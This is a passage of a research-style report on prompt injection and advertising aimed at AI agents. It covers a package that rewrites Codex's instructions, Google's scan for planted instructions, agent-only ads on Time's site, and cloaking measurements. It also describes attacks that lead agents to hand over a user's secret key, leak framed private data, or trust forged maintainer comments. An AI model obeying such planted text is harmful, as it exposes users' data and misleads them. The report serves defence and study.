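Haiou is a package that people install to get around the safety restrictions of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Drimel (2026), in *Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security risk*, explains that Haiou also edits the instructions Codex follows in every session, after which a greeting from the user makes Codex advertise a particular AI gateway, a service that passes users' requests on to AI models. Check Point, another seller of defences, found no sign that the gateway was malicious and did not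 see Haiou steal any data. The developer had apparently also experimented with Claude Code, which recognised the planted instruction in Check Point's tests and refused to follow it.

Unlike the attempt on the ad reviewer, this advertising reached its audience, although Drimel gives no number of users. No ad network or publisher took part, so neither could review the ad. The closest precedent is the 2014 browser extensions that inserted ads into other companies' pages. Haiou is harder to detect in one respect, because a security program that looks for suspicious code may miss a file of plain sentences. The sentences also stay in place, whereas an instruction planted on a web page affects an agent only when it reads a copy of that page. Drimel warns that someone could use the same method less visibly, for example to bias an agent's technical advice.

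Criminals have also started to sell tools for planting instructions. *Notes from Underground*, by Proofpoint, another security vendor, found subscriptions from around $150 a month for software that puts instructions in emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages. Sellers also planned to place them in malicious ads, such as in an image's description, where an agent may read them but most people won't. Proofpoint saw advertisements and demonstrations but no victims. It noted that attackers had changed their habits less than many security leaders expected, and suggested they had little reason to switch while deceiving people still worked so well.

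### Google's scan of the public web

Most of these reports start from striking cases, which can't show how common planted instructions are. In April 2026, Google published a broader search of Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion web pages every month. Google first used software to find phrases typical of planted instructions, then used Gemini to assess the purpose of each match and whether it fitted the rest of the page. Finally, people checked the results.

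The first step alone would have been badly misleading. Most of the matches were research papers, teaching material and security articles that quoted such instructions in order to explain them. Google sorted the genuine cases by purpose:

| Purpose | What Google found |
|---|---|
| Pranks | Many cases, such as text that changes an assistant's tone |
| Helpful guidance | Authors asking AI summaries to add relevant context |
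| Promotion | Text asking assistants to favour a business, some of it apparently produced by automated marketing software |
| Keeping agents away | Many simple requests, and at least one trap that sends agents to a page that never finishes loading |
| Stealing data | A small number, with little sophistication |
| Destroying files | A number of sites, with simple commands that Google thought unlikely to work |

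Google concluded that most of the people planting these instructions were individuals running experiments or pranks, and that they had not adopted the advanced methods in recent research. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the malicious category grew by 32%. At that pace, it would roughly triple in a year. But Google published no totals for any category, so the rise could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Google also didn't say what share of the cases were pranks or crude attempts.

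Of Unit 42's own detections, 28.6% were attempts to produce irrelevant output, 14.2% were attempts to destroy data and 9.5% were attempts to get past AI content moderation. Unit 42 gives no totals and doesn't make clear whether it counted pages or separate planted texts. If it counted texts, the page for military glasses may account for much of the 9.5%.

The vendors' findings also overlap. A page that tried to make agents buy running shoes appears in both Unit 42's and Zscaler's reports. OffSeq's *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* summarises ten cases found by Forcepoint, another security company, and notes that several sites shared templates. Adding up the companies' counts would therefore overstate the number of attackers. Google described attackers' interest as growing and their skill as limited. That fits its data better than the description in Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt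 injection is taking hold in the wild*, which covered Google's and Forcepoint's reports together and described the web as filling up with traps for agents.

Google's scan can't show whether planted instructions are rare in paid ads. It used Common Crawl, which holds mostly static pages and leaves out most social media. Scripts usually load paid ads, so the scan would miss most instructions planted in them.

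### How to harden an AI ad reviewer

One way to protect an AI reviewer is to show it the page as a person would see it. Software opens the page in a full browser, waits for delayed scripts, clicks the buttons and gives the model screenshots instead of code. This removes text hidden by its size or position. But 37.8% of the cases in Unit 42's data used plainly visible text, which screenshots also capture. Koide and colleagues point out that a model may treat a footer or faint small print, which people tend to ignore, as ordinary evidence.

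A reviewer that uses only screenshots can also approve an ad that is dangerous to agents, because some agents read the page's code.

| Where the planted text is | Reviewer that reads screenshots | Agent that reads the page's code |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the visible page, or at zero size | Misses it | Receives it |
| In an image's description | Misses it | Receives it |
| Drawn inside an image | Receives it | Misses it |
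| In plain, visible text | Receives it | Receives it |

The network therefore has to examine both versions, and the same applies to labelled ads that publishers serve only to agents. It can then compare them and reject the ad if it finds unexplained hidden text. The hidden text is itself evidence against the ad, so the network doesn't have to work out whether the glasses are a scam. There is a precedent in web search, where site owners were already hiding white text on white backgrounds 25 years ago (Walsh, 2026, *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*).

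Honest pages also contain hidden text, such as closed menus and descriptions for screen readers, so an ad network can't reject every page that has it. If 100 of a million landing pages contained planted instructions, a check that caught all 100 but also flagged 1% of the honest pages would flag about 10,100 pages. Only about 1 in 100 of those would be hostile. A sensible network would use a second check, as Google did in its scan, to find out whether the hidden text is written for a machine. The rule can be stricter for the ad itself than for the landing page, because there are few honest reasons to hide text in a short ad.

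An attacker can't use cloaking to avoid this check when the instruction is meant for the reviewer, since the reviewer has to receive it. But the attacker can show an instruction meant for agents only to them and send the reviewer a clean page. The check also misses visible deception, such as AdInject's false claim.

The network can also limit what a planted instruction achieves by using one model to read the page and a separate program to make the decision. The model cannot approve anything. It fills in a fixed form with the product, the price, the main claims and the address where buyers pay. The second program never receives the page's text, and decides using the form and the network's own records about the advertiser. For the military glasses, the form would have no field for a compliance team's approval, so that claim would never reach the second program.

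The page could still trick the first model into filling in the form wrongly. If the second program is also a language model, a free-text field could carry an instruction to it. Numbers and fixed choices leave less room for such instructions, and ordinary software can copy the payment address directly from the browser. Unit 42 recommends building such defences into a system's design as well as training the model, but reports no tests of them.

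Koide and colleagues tested a related set of defences called InjectDefuser on phishing detection, a task close to ad review. It encloses the page's content between markers that the attacker can't predict, and instructs the model to treat everything inside as evidence and never as instructions. It breaks the web address into parts so that the model can find the real domain more easily. It can also look up the genuine domains of the brand that the page appears to represent, and it rejects any answer that isn't in the expected form. Across several models, these measures made attacks succeed less often in controlled tests and on real phishing sites, while phishing detection remained useful. Koide and colleagues don't claim that the measures make a model immune. Gavish (2026) takes a similar view of Google's own products in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt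 injections*, writing that indirect prompt injection is not a problem you "solve" and then leave behind.

Looking up genuine domains fits with Zscaler's finding that no model accepted the fake DeBank page when it could see the real one. This check works best for ads that impersonate a known company. The military glasses had no genuine site to compare with, so a reviewer would have needed other evidence, such as the advertiser's history or complaints from buyers. Rejecting malformed answers helps only if the ad stays offline until a review succeeds. Keeping the ad offline protects readers, but an attacker who submits many confusing ads could still fill the human review queue and delay honest advertisers.

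## Sponsored content served only to AI agents

Attackers usually hide the instructions they plant for AI models, but Time magazine has openly sold ads aimed at AI agents since July 2026. The ads are labeled "sponsored" and name the advertiser, but people who visit Time's website never see them.

### How Time sells ads to agents

In June 2026, Time began converting its web pages into markdown, a plain-text format that leaves out the design and images and is easier for AI systems to read. *Time and Axios turn AI prominence into advertising revenue* (Ponsford, 2026) reported that month that Time was already earning money from the markdown version. Ads followed on 28 July, according to *What TIME learned from a month of selling ads to bots* (The Media Copilot, 2026).

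Time allows only the AI agents on an "allow list" of about 70 onto its site, according to Marketing Brew's *Some companies are using ads to influence AI agents*. Time's chief operating officer, Mark Howard, says that bots outnumber people on the site on most days, and that bot visits jump when it publishes a Time100 list. Those visits had earned Time little, so it decided to sell them to advertisers.

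Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents* describes how these ads are made and placed. Mobian, an advertising technology firm, generates a question-and-answer ad from the advertiser's brief, then turns it into a PDF for the advertiser's staff to check and approve. Time places one ad per page and can choose pages by topic, list or date. It charges a premium but does not disclose the price. The first buyers were Ally Bank, an online bank, and the Project Management Institute, a professional association.

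An advertiser is paying for the chance that an AI system will repeat its claims. Mobian's chief executive, Jonah Goodhart, told Digiday that an ad seen by a person influences one person, while a change in what ChatGPT says about a brand could reach all of ChatGPT's users. Howard adds that AI systems store what they collect, so one visit may affect many later answers. His evidence is that AI services visit some Time articles more often than they cite them. That would be good evidence if Time could count every citation, but an outside company sees only a sample of AI services' answers.

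Evidence that the ads work is also thin. Mobian asks AI search engines the questions in the ad and scores how visible the brand is, how favourably the answers describe it and how accurate they are. A score could improve for other reasons, such as a change to the model, and it is weak evidence of how the engines answer questions phrased differently. Goodhart called the response to the ads "extremely positive" but gave Digiday no figures. Even so, Time had held more than 30 meetings with brands by late October and several new advertisers were launching campaigns, according to *Pourquoi les éditeurs ajoutent des publicités invisibles destinées aux agents IA* (2026), Le Fil IA's summary of a report by The Information.

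### What Time sends to each visitor

Time tells AI agents from people by the name in the User-Agent string, before the request reaches the website itself. The first news reports did not explain this. Lane (2026), in *How Time Serves Ads to AI Agents*, worked it out by requesting the same pages under different names.

| Declared visitor | What Time sent |
|---|---|
| Chrome | The normal page |
| Google's and Bing's search crawlers | The normal page |
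| Agents of OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity | The markdown copy, with an ad on about a quarter of pages |
| Crawlers of Meta and Common Crawl | A refusal |

The agents in the third row included crawlers that collect training data, crawlers that build search indexes and fetchers that open a page when a user asks about it. Because Time refuses Common Crawl, outsiders who search that archive, as Google did for planted instructions, would not find Time's ads.

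Lane's first test gave a different result. It used curl, a common program for downloading pages, and Time refused requests under three of the names: OpenAI's GPTBot and ChatGPT-User, and Anthropic's Claude-User. Lane inferred that Time was blocking training crawlers and live fetchers and serving ads only to search crawlers. But when Lane sent the same three names from a Python program, all of them received the markdown and the ads.

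The likely cause is the way each program opens an encrypted connection. The technical details differ between programs, and Fastly, which delivers Time's web pages, uses them to detect suspicious visitors. Lane found no other explanation for the difference, but this is an inference that Fastly has not confirmed. Curl worked normally when it claimed to be Chrome. Lane described the first test as "measuring curl" rather than Time's policy.

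Two days later, Schmalbach (2026), in *TIME Is Serving AI Bots a Different Website, With Ads Built In*, again reported that Time blocked GPTBot and ChatGPT-User, probably because of the same problem. Other parts of the two inspections agree. Schmalbach received 303,235 bytes for a health article when identifying as Chrome and 13,409 when identifying as Anthropic's ClaudeBot. That article carried no ad, but the bot version of a list of inventions contained an ad for Ally, and the bot version of the business section contained one for the Project Management Institute. Neither ad appeared in the versions for people.

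Lane also found ads in news articles, between the headline and the first paragraph. On pages with an ad, the ad made up 41% to 70% of the data. The Project Management Institute's ad, for example, took up 20 kilobytes of pages that were about 30 kilobytes each. Lane doesn't give the number of pages in the sample, so "a quarter of pages" is a rough figure.

Ally's ad begins with the label and a description of the bank. It then has two tables of facts with a column for sources, a list of claims, and seven questions with answers. One question is which banks offer early direct deposit. The answers name Ally first and are vague about its competitors. The ad also repeats the questions and answers in a format that software can read. Its links go through Time's domain so that clicks can be matched to a particular ad view.

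The ads Lane and Schmalbach describe contain claims about the advertisers, not instructions to the model. This means they are not prompt injection, so filters for prompt injection are not designed to remove them.

### How the label gets lost

Each ad begins with a line that identifies it as sponsored and names the advertiser. Howard told Marketing Brew that each ad also closes with a note on where its content came from and a statement that the ad has ended. A model that reads the whole page in order therefore receives the disclosure.

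Many AI search systems split each page into short pieces, often called chunks, and store them separately. When a user asks a question, the system gives the model only the pieces that best match the question.

Suppose a system splits a 20-kilobyte ad into ten equal pieces. The first contains the opening label, the last contains the closing statement, and the other eight contain only the advertiser's text, stored under Time's address. If a user asks which banks offer early direct deposit, the system will probably retrieve one of the middle pieces, which contains almost exactly that question. The model would then receive Ally's answer, with Time as its source and no sign that Ally paid for it.

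Time's pages also contain invisible markers around each ad, which a system could use to attach the label to every piece. Lane wrote in early August that no AI developer had said its system recognised the markers.

Even a label that reaches the model may not reach the user. Fast Company Middle East's *The next ad market may be built for machines* argues that disclosure has to work as data. Under this approach, the model must recognise that the material is commercial, keep track of that while processing the page and tell the user when the material affects the answer. No settled standard requires an AI system to do this. In the shopping experiments described earlier, a clear sponsored tag made agents only slightly less likely to choose a product, so relying on the model to discount sponsored products is a weak substitute for telling the user.

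The user can't easily check, either. Someone who doubts an answer can normally open the page it cites, but here the link leads to the version for people, which doesn't contain the ad.

### Perplexity's objection and Time's defence

Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, responded in less than two weeks. It confirmed it had stopped the ads from influencing its search index, according to Digiday's *Perplexity blocks Time’s ads served to AI agents, calling them ‘deceptive’*. Its communications chief, Jesse Dwyer, called markdown ads "deceptive advertising" and warned that publishers who use them could lose standing in the index, including part of their trust score. Perplexity did not explain how it defines deception or how it blocks the ads.

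Time rejects the charge. Howard told The Media Copilot that the format is "the most transparent and cleanest way" to present the information to an AI crawler. Time, which also licenses content to Perplexity, met the company and showed it the markdown and the normal page side by side. Time did not change its position after the meeting or because of the dispute, and Howard says Perplexity's crawlers have not slowed down. Goodhart defends the content of the ads, arguing that models often get facts about brands wrong, that the ads supply current information approved by the brand, and that a model can ignore it.

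Time does tell the crawler who paid, but the ad is ultimately meant to influence a person, who may receive the claim without the label. Goodhart's point about accuracy is fair for simple facts, such as when a bank was founded, but weaker for a comparison of banks that one of them has approved. The evidence is stronger for Perplexity's concern about what users see than for an accusation that Time set out to deceive anyone.

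Whether the practice counts as cloaking, a term that normally implies deception, depends on the same distinction. Lane considers it a textbook case because the content depends on the visitor's declared name. Rob Derow of the consultancy BCG X told Digiday that AI companies might come to see it as cloaking and penalise publishers. Time gives Google's search crawler the same page it gives people, which avoids a conflict with Google's long-standing rules against cloaking.

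Perplexity gave up its own advertising in February 2026 over worries about trust in its answers, according to MacRumors' *Perplexity Abandons AI Advertising Strategy Over Trust Worries* (2026). Cloudflare accused the company of posing as an ordinary Chrome browser when sites blocked its declared crawler, in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025). A crawler that did this on Time's site would probably receive the page meant for people, without the ad.

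Digiday's report names no other AI company that had blocked the ads. Shiv Gupta, who runs a training company for the advertising industry, expected that others might block them too, to protect users' trust and to keep control of how their services make money.

Blocking ads could discourage publishers from labelling them. The markers that Time puts around its ads make them easy to recognise, so they are probably easy to remove. A publisher that worked the same claims into an article without a label would be harder to catch. Perplexity's threat to lower a publisher's trust score offers some protection against this, but only if Perplexity can detect unlabelled ads.

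### Other companies that sell agent ads

Oasy, a start-up in Amsterdam, offers a similar service to any publisher. Its software detects AI agents and gives them a sponsored message that people don't receive. Publishers pay nothing, and advertisers pay per thousand views by bots, according to *Can publishers sell ads to bots?* (2026) by The Media Copilot, which runs Oasy's software on its own site.

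Oasy tries to prevent ads from losing their labels by making each message short and putting the disclosure in the same piece of text. This should work better than a single label above a long ad, although Oasy doesn't control where another company's system splits the page. Oasy's co-founder, Choy Travers, thinks AI companies are responsible if they remove the label.

A proposed standard, *Agentic Branded Content* (2026), appeared on 10 June, before Time's first ads. When an agent requests a page, the publisher's delivery system asks an outside provider for a "brand card" that suits the topic. If the provider has one, the system adds it to the page. The card is short, so it has a good chance of not being split, but the sample, for a Renault car, includes only the words "Brand · Renault" to identify the brand and no statement that anyone paid for it.

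The design repeats two weaknesses from ordinary advertising and adds a third:

- The provider chooses the card when the agent requests the page, so the publisher may never have reviewed it. The attacker behind the fake Vonage ads used a similar arrangement to swap harmless ads for malicious ones.
- Publishers can list their authorised providers in a file called abc.txt, modelled on ads.txt. The file is optional, and like ads.txt it doesn't identify advertisers.
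- The card becomes part of the page's own text, so no frame separates it from the article.

Nothing suggests that anyone has abused these systems. Ally and the Project Management Institute are established organisations, and people approved their ads. The risk would grow if providers let unknown advertisers buy cards automatically, since no human visitor would notice a bad one.

More publishers may soon have pages for such ads. The Economist and another major news publisher are also testing versions of their sites for agents, according to Digiday's *How Time and others are rebuilding parts of the web*.

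### Ads that people see inside ChatGPT

OpenAI runs its own ad system, which shows ads to people. By the end of August 2026, the system had tens of thousands of advertisers and was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents. A user who clicks on an ad in ChatGPT can start a conversation with an agent sponsored by a business, ask it questions, and then follow a link to the company's website. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents*, reports that this conversation is labeled and separate from the user's original one. Only selected advertisers in the United States were taking part.

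| | Time's agent ads | Sponsored Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the ad system | The publisher and Mobian | OpenAI |
| Who receives the ad | AI agents | The user |
| Where the label appears | In text that the agent reads | On the user's screen |
| How the ad may affect ChatGPT's answers | The model may repeat its claims | OpenAI says ads don't change answers |

The last entry is based on OpenAI's stated policy in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI also inspects landing pages with a crawler, OAI-AdsBot (Search Engine Roundtable, *OAI-AdsBot*, 2026). Because the crawler's requests include its name, a dishonest advertiser could cloak the page by showing the crawler a different version, but a user who clicked through could still complain.

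A company in OpenAI's position can keep ads and answers apart because it controls both. It also has a commercial reason to filter out ads aimed at agents, since advertisers can use them to reach its users without paying it. Fast Company Middle East says companies with their own ad business may treat the publishers' format as competition.

### Measuring how websites treat agents

Time's case shows that a site can treat agents differently from people. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) measured how many sites did so in October 2026. It uses "cloaking" for any change in content that depends on whether the visitor is a declared agent, even if the site's operator doesn't mean to deceive.

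As in earlier research on cloaking, they had to separate special treatment from a page's ordinary changes, so they visited each page 18 times within a minute or two:

1. They opened the page as Chrome.
2. They opened it under 15 other identities in random order, including ChatGPT-User, Googlebot, Firefox and an invented research bot. Somewhere in this sequence they inserted another visit as Chrome.
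3. They opened it as Chrome a final time.

The visiting program, network address and encrypted connection details stayed the same. For nearly all the identities, only the declared name changed, which avoided the mistake in Lane's first test.

To compare two copies of a page, the researchers counted how many five-word sequences they shared. The result is a difference score between 0 for identical text and 1 for nothing in common. They then calculated:

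displacement = difference between the agent's copy and the closer of the first and last Chrome copies − difference between those two Chrome copies

In a hypothetical example, the agent's copy of a page differs from the closer of two Chrome copies by 0.30. If the two Chrome copies differ from each other by 0.28, the displacement is only 0.02, and the page probably just changes a lot. If they differ by 0.05, the displacement is 0.25, well above the study's threshold of 0.05. One added paragraph may hardly change the score of a long page, so a second measure counts text that appears only in the agent's copy.

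As a control, the researchers processed the extra Chrome visit as if it were an agent's, and their method wrongly flagged altered content on 0.9% of sites. Simply comparing the text flagged 7.2% of sites for the same visit and 7.7% to 8.9% for the AI agents, so it barely distinguished special treatment from ordinary changes in content.

The study began with the 10,000 most popular domains but was left with 4,705 sites, because many domains host no ordinary web pages or refused even Chrome, and others belonged to the same site as another domain.

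| Declared name | Sites that refused it | Sites that altered the page |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome (control visit) | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Firefox | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Unknown research bot | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Claude-User | 17.7% | 3.2% |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% | 4.6% |
| Googlebot | 21.6% | 5.3% |
| ClaudeBot | 27.8% | 4.1% |

Sites therefore refused requests far more often than they altered content. Most of the alterations were not specific to AI, since the unknown bot also received a changed page on 2.9% of sites. A difference of about 1.7 percentage points can be attributed to the ChatGPT-User name.

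The refusal rates don't show how often sites refuse the real ChatGPT, because Chen and colleagues sent requests that claimed to be from ChatGPT-User but did not come from OpenAI's addresses. To see how much this mattered, they asked Anthropic's real fetcher to open 180 pages that sites had refused to serve to their imitation of Claude-User. It received 77% of them. The fetcher itself declined to open another 14%, for example because the site had opted out, and the sites blocked only 2%. Most of these sites seem to be turning away unverified visitors, not Claude. The researchers did not test any other company's fetcher this way.

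Websites can list the crawlers they don't want in a public file called robots.txt, but 88% of refusals of live fetchers came from sites whose file did not exclude them. Companies that deliver and protect web pages make many of the decisions to refuse. Cloudflare and Akamai served 49% of the sites and accounted for 75% of the refusals.

Refusals and alterations also affected what users would learn. The researchers had six models answer questions from the agent's copy of a page and from the Chrome copy, and another model judged whether the answers differed in an important way. Two Chrome copies of the same page led to such differences in up to 25% of cases. Compared with this baseline, important differences were 83 to 100 percentage points more common when the agent received only a refusal page, and 61 to 78 points more common when it received a shortened page.

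### Text that only agents receive

Agent-only text like Time's was very rare. A language model flagged 177 sites, mostly for block notices and sign-in requests. The researchers checked by hand and found four sites that addressed AI systems in text that Chrome did not receive. Two provided documentation for programming agents, and one introduced its documentation to AI readers.

The fourth was a major news publisher whose pages carried a bank's sponsored copy. Chen and colleagues don't name the publisher but connect it to Schmalbach's report about Time. Their study independently confirmed the practice but found no second publisher doing this among the 4,705 sites.

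The detector probably missed little text of the kind it was looking for. It found 97% of the changes planted on test pages, including all the text addressed to agents. The test was somewhat easy because the planted text used the same sorts of phrases that the detector searched for.

Of the 77 sites where the detector found text aimed at AI models, 76 sent the same text to ordinary browsers. Some sites also offer a markdown version to any visitor that requests it. Nineteen of these versions contained text addressed to AI systems, mostly to point them to other files. Three included text meant to steer the model, such as one company's instructions on how to describe the company and which categories to leave it out of.

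### Directives in llms.txt

Another open channel is llms.txt, a file in which a site describes itself to language models. Of the 6,648 domains that returned a page, 1,144 (17%) had one. About 70 sites used the file to give models instructions, such as how to describe the company, which of its products to recommend or why to prefer its pages to other sources.

Chen and colleagues tested whether such directives change answers. They took 66 of them and wrote 118 questions whose answers the directives might affect. They gave six models the site's home page and the part of the file around the directive. The models answered each question once with the directive and once without it.

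| | Directive removed | Directive kept |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions to the model | 50.0% | 56.9% |
| Warning that retrieved content is untrusted | 46.8% | 53.5% |

The percentages show how many answers agreed with the directive. Half agreed even without it, presumably because a company's home page already describes the company the way the company wants. The directive added about seven percentage points, and the warning barely reduced that. The test used modest-sized open models and gave them the file directly, so it can't show how often a commercial agent would find and follow such a directive on its own.

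The file can be inaccurate even though it is public. Time's llms.txt permits OpenAI, Perplexity and two other companies and disallows everyone else, but Lane still received the markdown and the ads under every Anthropic name.

### A malicious page for agents only

The method Time uses to deliver ads could also deliver an attack. Zychlinski (2025), in *A Whole New World*, demonstrated this with an internal test site that showed programming documentation to people. When the site recognised an AI agent, it instead sent a page that asked the agent to prove its identity with a secret key stored on the user's computer.

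Zychlinski tried the page on Cursor, a programming tool with a built-in agent, using Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the attack succeeded with all three. Like the ad in AdInject, the page presented the harmful action as a necessary step in the task. A user who opened the same address would have found nothing wrong. The site could also send the genuine documentation once it had the key, so the agent would finish its work and the user would have no reason to investigate.

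Zychlinski's demonstration is small. He does not report the number of attempts, and all three models are now old. The demonstration shows the attack is possible, but the study of 4,705 sites suggests it is not common on popular websites. None of the four sites with agent-only text was trying to steal anything.

But most attackers are unlikely to be found on popular websites, because they could set up a new site and bring agents to it through search results or ads. The researchers also visited from IP addresses that didn't belong to any AI company, so a site that served its hostile page only to Anthropic's or OpenAI's published addresses would have shown them the harmless one.

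## Controls that carry over to automated readers

Verifying an advertiser's identity works the same way whether a person or an AI agent will read the ad. Other controls that check the buyer, the ad's content or its route to the reader can also protect agents, but most need changes first.

### Checking the buyer

A company that sells ads aimed at AI agents can ask advertisers for company documents, check that the payment comes from the same company, and keep a record of both. These checks matter more when only agents receive the ad, because no visitor to the site will see a bad one and complain. A stolen or rented account can still pass them. They also cover only people who buy advertising, so they do nothing about a hostile review or comment.

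It is unclear whether Time, Oasy or OpenAI's ad platform requires such checks. The advertiser's staff approve each of Time's ads, which shows that the advertiser agreed to the text but not how Time would treat an unknown advertiser.

A company that sells ads aimed at AI agents could publish an archive of them, which would partly make up for the lack of human witnesses. For each ad, the archive would list the buyer's verified name, the dates it ran and the exact text that agents received. Competitors, journalists and AI companies could then inspect ads they would otherwise never see.

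### Fixing the approved text

The fake Vonage campaign worked because the advertiser could replace an ad after The New York Times had accepted it. A text ad for agents is easier to protect, because the seller can store all of it and compare every copy it serves with the approved one. It can do this with a fingerprint of the text, which changes if even a comma does:

1. A reviewer approves the complete ad in the form that agents will receive, including the sponsored label, the links and any data meant only for software.
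2. The seller computes the ad's fingerprint and stores it with the buyer's name.
3. When an agent requests a page, the seller's system computes the fingerprint of the ad it is about to insert.
4. If the two match, the ad goes out. If they differ, the page goes out without an ad, and the new text goes to a reviewer.

The advertiser must not control the last two steps, or it could swap the ad and skip the check. The fingerprint also has to come from the text that agents receive. Mobian shows advertisers a PDF, and a fingerprint of that PDF would not reveal a change in the version on Time's pages.

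SourTrade's operators evaded antivirus programs by giving each victim a file with a new fingerprint. That works against a list of known bad files, but not against a seller that accepts only known good text. This control limits flexibility, because an ad that a model writes afresh for each request has no fingerprint in advance. The seller would instead have to choose among versions that a reviewer has already approved.

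An exact fingerprint is too strict for the landing page, where an honest shop may change its prices every day. The seller can instead store the approved page's five-word sequences and measure how many have changed, using the same kind of difference score as Chen and colleagues in their study of agent-targeted cloaking. Suppose an attacker inserts a 20-word instruction in the middle of a page, and no five-word sequence occurs twice:

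| Length of approved page | Sequences in both versions | Sequences in either version | Difference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 words | 392 | 420 | 0.067 |
| 4,000 words | 3,992 | 4,020 | 0.007 |

With a threshold of 0.05, the seller would notice the instruction on the short page and miss it on the long one. The seller should therefore also list the new sentences, however small their share of the page. When Chen and colleagues planted changes on test pages, the difference score alone missed most added text, and a count of added words alone missed every deletion.

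The seller also needs to repeat the check at unpredictable times and under several identities, because the landing page may be cloaked. The seller can't send requests from an AI company's addresses, but it can ask that company's product to open the page, as Chen and colleagues did with Anthropic's fetcher.

### How an agent gets around the browser's frames

Checks before publication will miss some bad ads, so an agent needs its own version of the isolation that browsers give people. The browser still stops code in one frame from reading another, but an agent may read both frames and carry information from one to the other.

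Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, tested this with BrowserOS, an open-source browser with a built-in agent. They put a page with private information, such as emails or insurance details, in a frame inside a page from a different site. The user asked the agent to summarise the whole page and write the summary in a text box on the outer page. In every test, with all three models, the agent copied private information out of the frame, even though nobody had planted an instruction. When the agent instead visited the two pages one after the other, it leaked nothing unless an attacker intervened.

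An attacker can cause the same leak deliberately. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browsers with AI features in January and February 2026. In ChatGPT Atlas, a hostile page got the agent to read a frame from another site and submit its contents through a form. The attack works only if the framed site allows other sites to display it and its cookie settings are loose enough. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet also gave their agents enough access for such an attack to work if a prompt injection succeeded.

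Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that the attack could also run in the other direction, with a malicious ad in a frame stealing from the page around it. In these browsers, the barrier between the ad and the page is only as strong as the model's resistance to prompt injection.

### Chrome's limits on its agent

Google's design for Chrome is meant to restore the barrier by limiting which sites the agent can use for each task. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes two lists of sites. The agent may read sites on the first list, and may also click and type on sites on the second. A separate component, which never sees untrusted web content, decides which sites are relevant to the task.

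If a user asks the agent to compare running shoes on a review site and buy a pair from a shop, Chrome puts the review site on the list of sites the agent may read and the shop on the list of sites where it may also act. An ad in a frame from an unrelated company is on neither list, so Chrome doesn't show it to the model. If the model proposes opening the ad's landing page, Chrome runs another check on whether that site is relevant. When the model writes a web address itself, Chrome allows only known public addresses, because a tricked model could otherwise leak private data by putting it in an address.

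A second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal. It receives only a description of the action, not the page, so text on the page cannot reach it directly. The check should stop an ad that diverts the agent to an unrelated task. An ad like AdInject's, which presents a click as a step in the user's task, might still pass if the description repeats the ad's claim.

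The first version tracked only the sites where the agent could act, so it did not enforce the full design's separate reading list. That may explain why Chrome's agent could read frames from other sites, as Roesner and Kohlbrenner found, although they did not demonstrate a complete attack on Chrome. Google tests the agent with automated attacks and prioritizes hostile content delivered through ads, but Parker doesn't report how often those attacks succeed.

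Even the full design would let through a hostile review on the shop's own site, because the agent has to read that site. It would also let through ads that an outside script writes directly into the shop's page, because the browser treats them as the shop's own. Iqbal found that the browser's usual method misattributed 75.6% of third-party elements that lead to another page and 92.2% of those that submit a form.

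### Why a written label can be forged

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* shows that a simpler remedy, labeling each piece of text with its source, is not a safe way to help the model tell the shop's words from an ad's. The label and the ad reach the model as the same kind of text, so an ad can include a passage that looks like the end of the ad and the start of a new item from the shop. Ordinary software would treat the whole passage as part of the ad because it has the ad's exact endpoint, but the model has to infer where the ad ends from punctuation and layout, and can be wrong.

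The researchers used this method against three programming agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. A developer asked the agent to apply only a fix recommended by the project's maintainer. An attacker's comment contained what looked like a second comment under the maintainer's name, and the agents accepted the forgery. Inexact imitations could still work. In tests on GPT-5.2 with JSON, a common data format, forgeries with the wrong punctuation succeeded 36% to 43% of the time, about as often as a closer imitation (42%). With data from web pages, the wrong punctuation cut the success rate from 100% to between 20% and 53%, depending on the characters used.

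Training a model to ignore planted instructions does not solve this, because the forged text contains no instruction to ignore. In a simulated office with email, banking and other tools, planted instructions succeeded against an agent using GPT-5.2 in only 0.2% of trials, while forged data succeeded in 49.1%. The researchers tested several defences with the same model:

| Defence | Forged data succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
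|---|---|---|
| None beyond the model's training | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| A random code in each label | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Strict tracking of where data came from | 0% | 36.5% |

An attacker who can't guess the random code can't copy the label. ChatGPT Atlas used such codes for buttons and links, and the attack on browser agents failed against it. But some forgeries don't need a valid label. For example, a false transaction added to a list still changed the agent's total.

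Strict tracking worked because the agent's software itself recorded where data came from, so planted text could not alter the records. The software also treated everything derived from untrusted data as untrusted, which blocked many ordinary tasks.

### Keeping track of where text came from

Newer designs also keep the record of origin outside the text and try to keep the agent more useful. Wang and colleagues' defence, SOPGuard, labels data with the site it came from and applies the same label to anything the agent writes using that data. Before the agent enters the data on a different site, the software prompts the user. This stopped every leak on their benchmark and slowed the browser by less than 6%. But it does not stop an ad that persuades the agent to press the shop's own "buy" button, because no data has to move between sites.

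Iqbal's system, INTACT, records which script created or changed each part of the page. It then shows the model one element at a time. A hostile ad can influence the model's decision about the ad itself, but the model never receives the ad's text when it considers the "buy" button. INTACT also prompts the user before the agent acts on anything from a third party.

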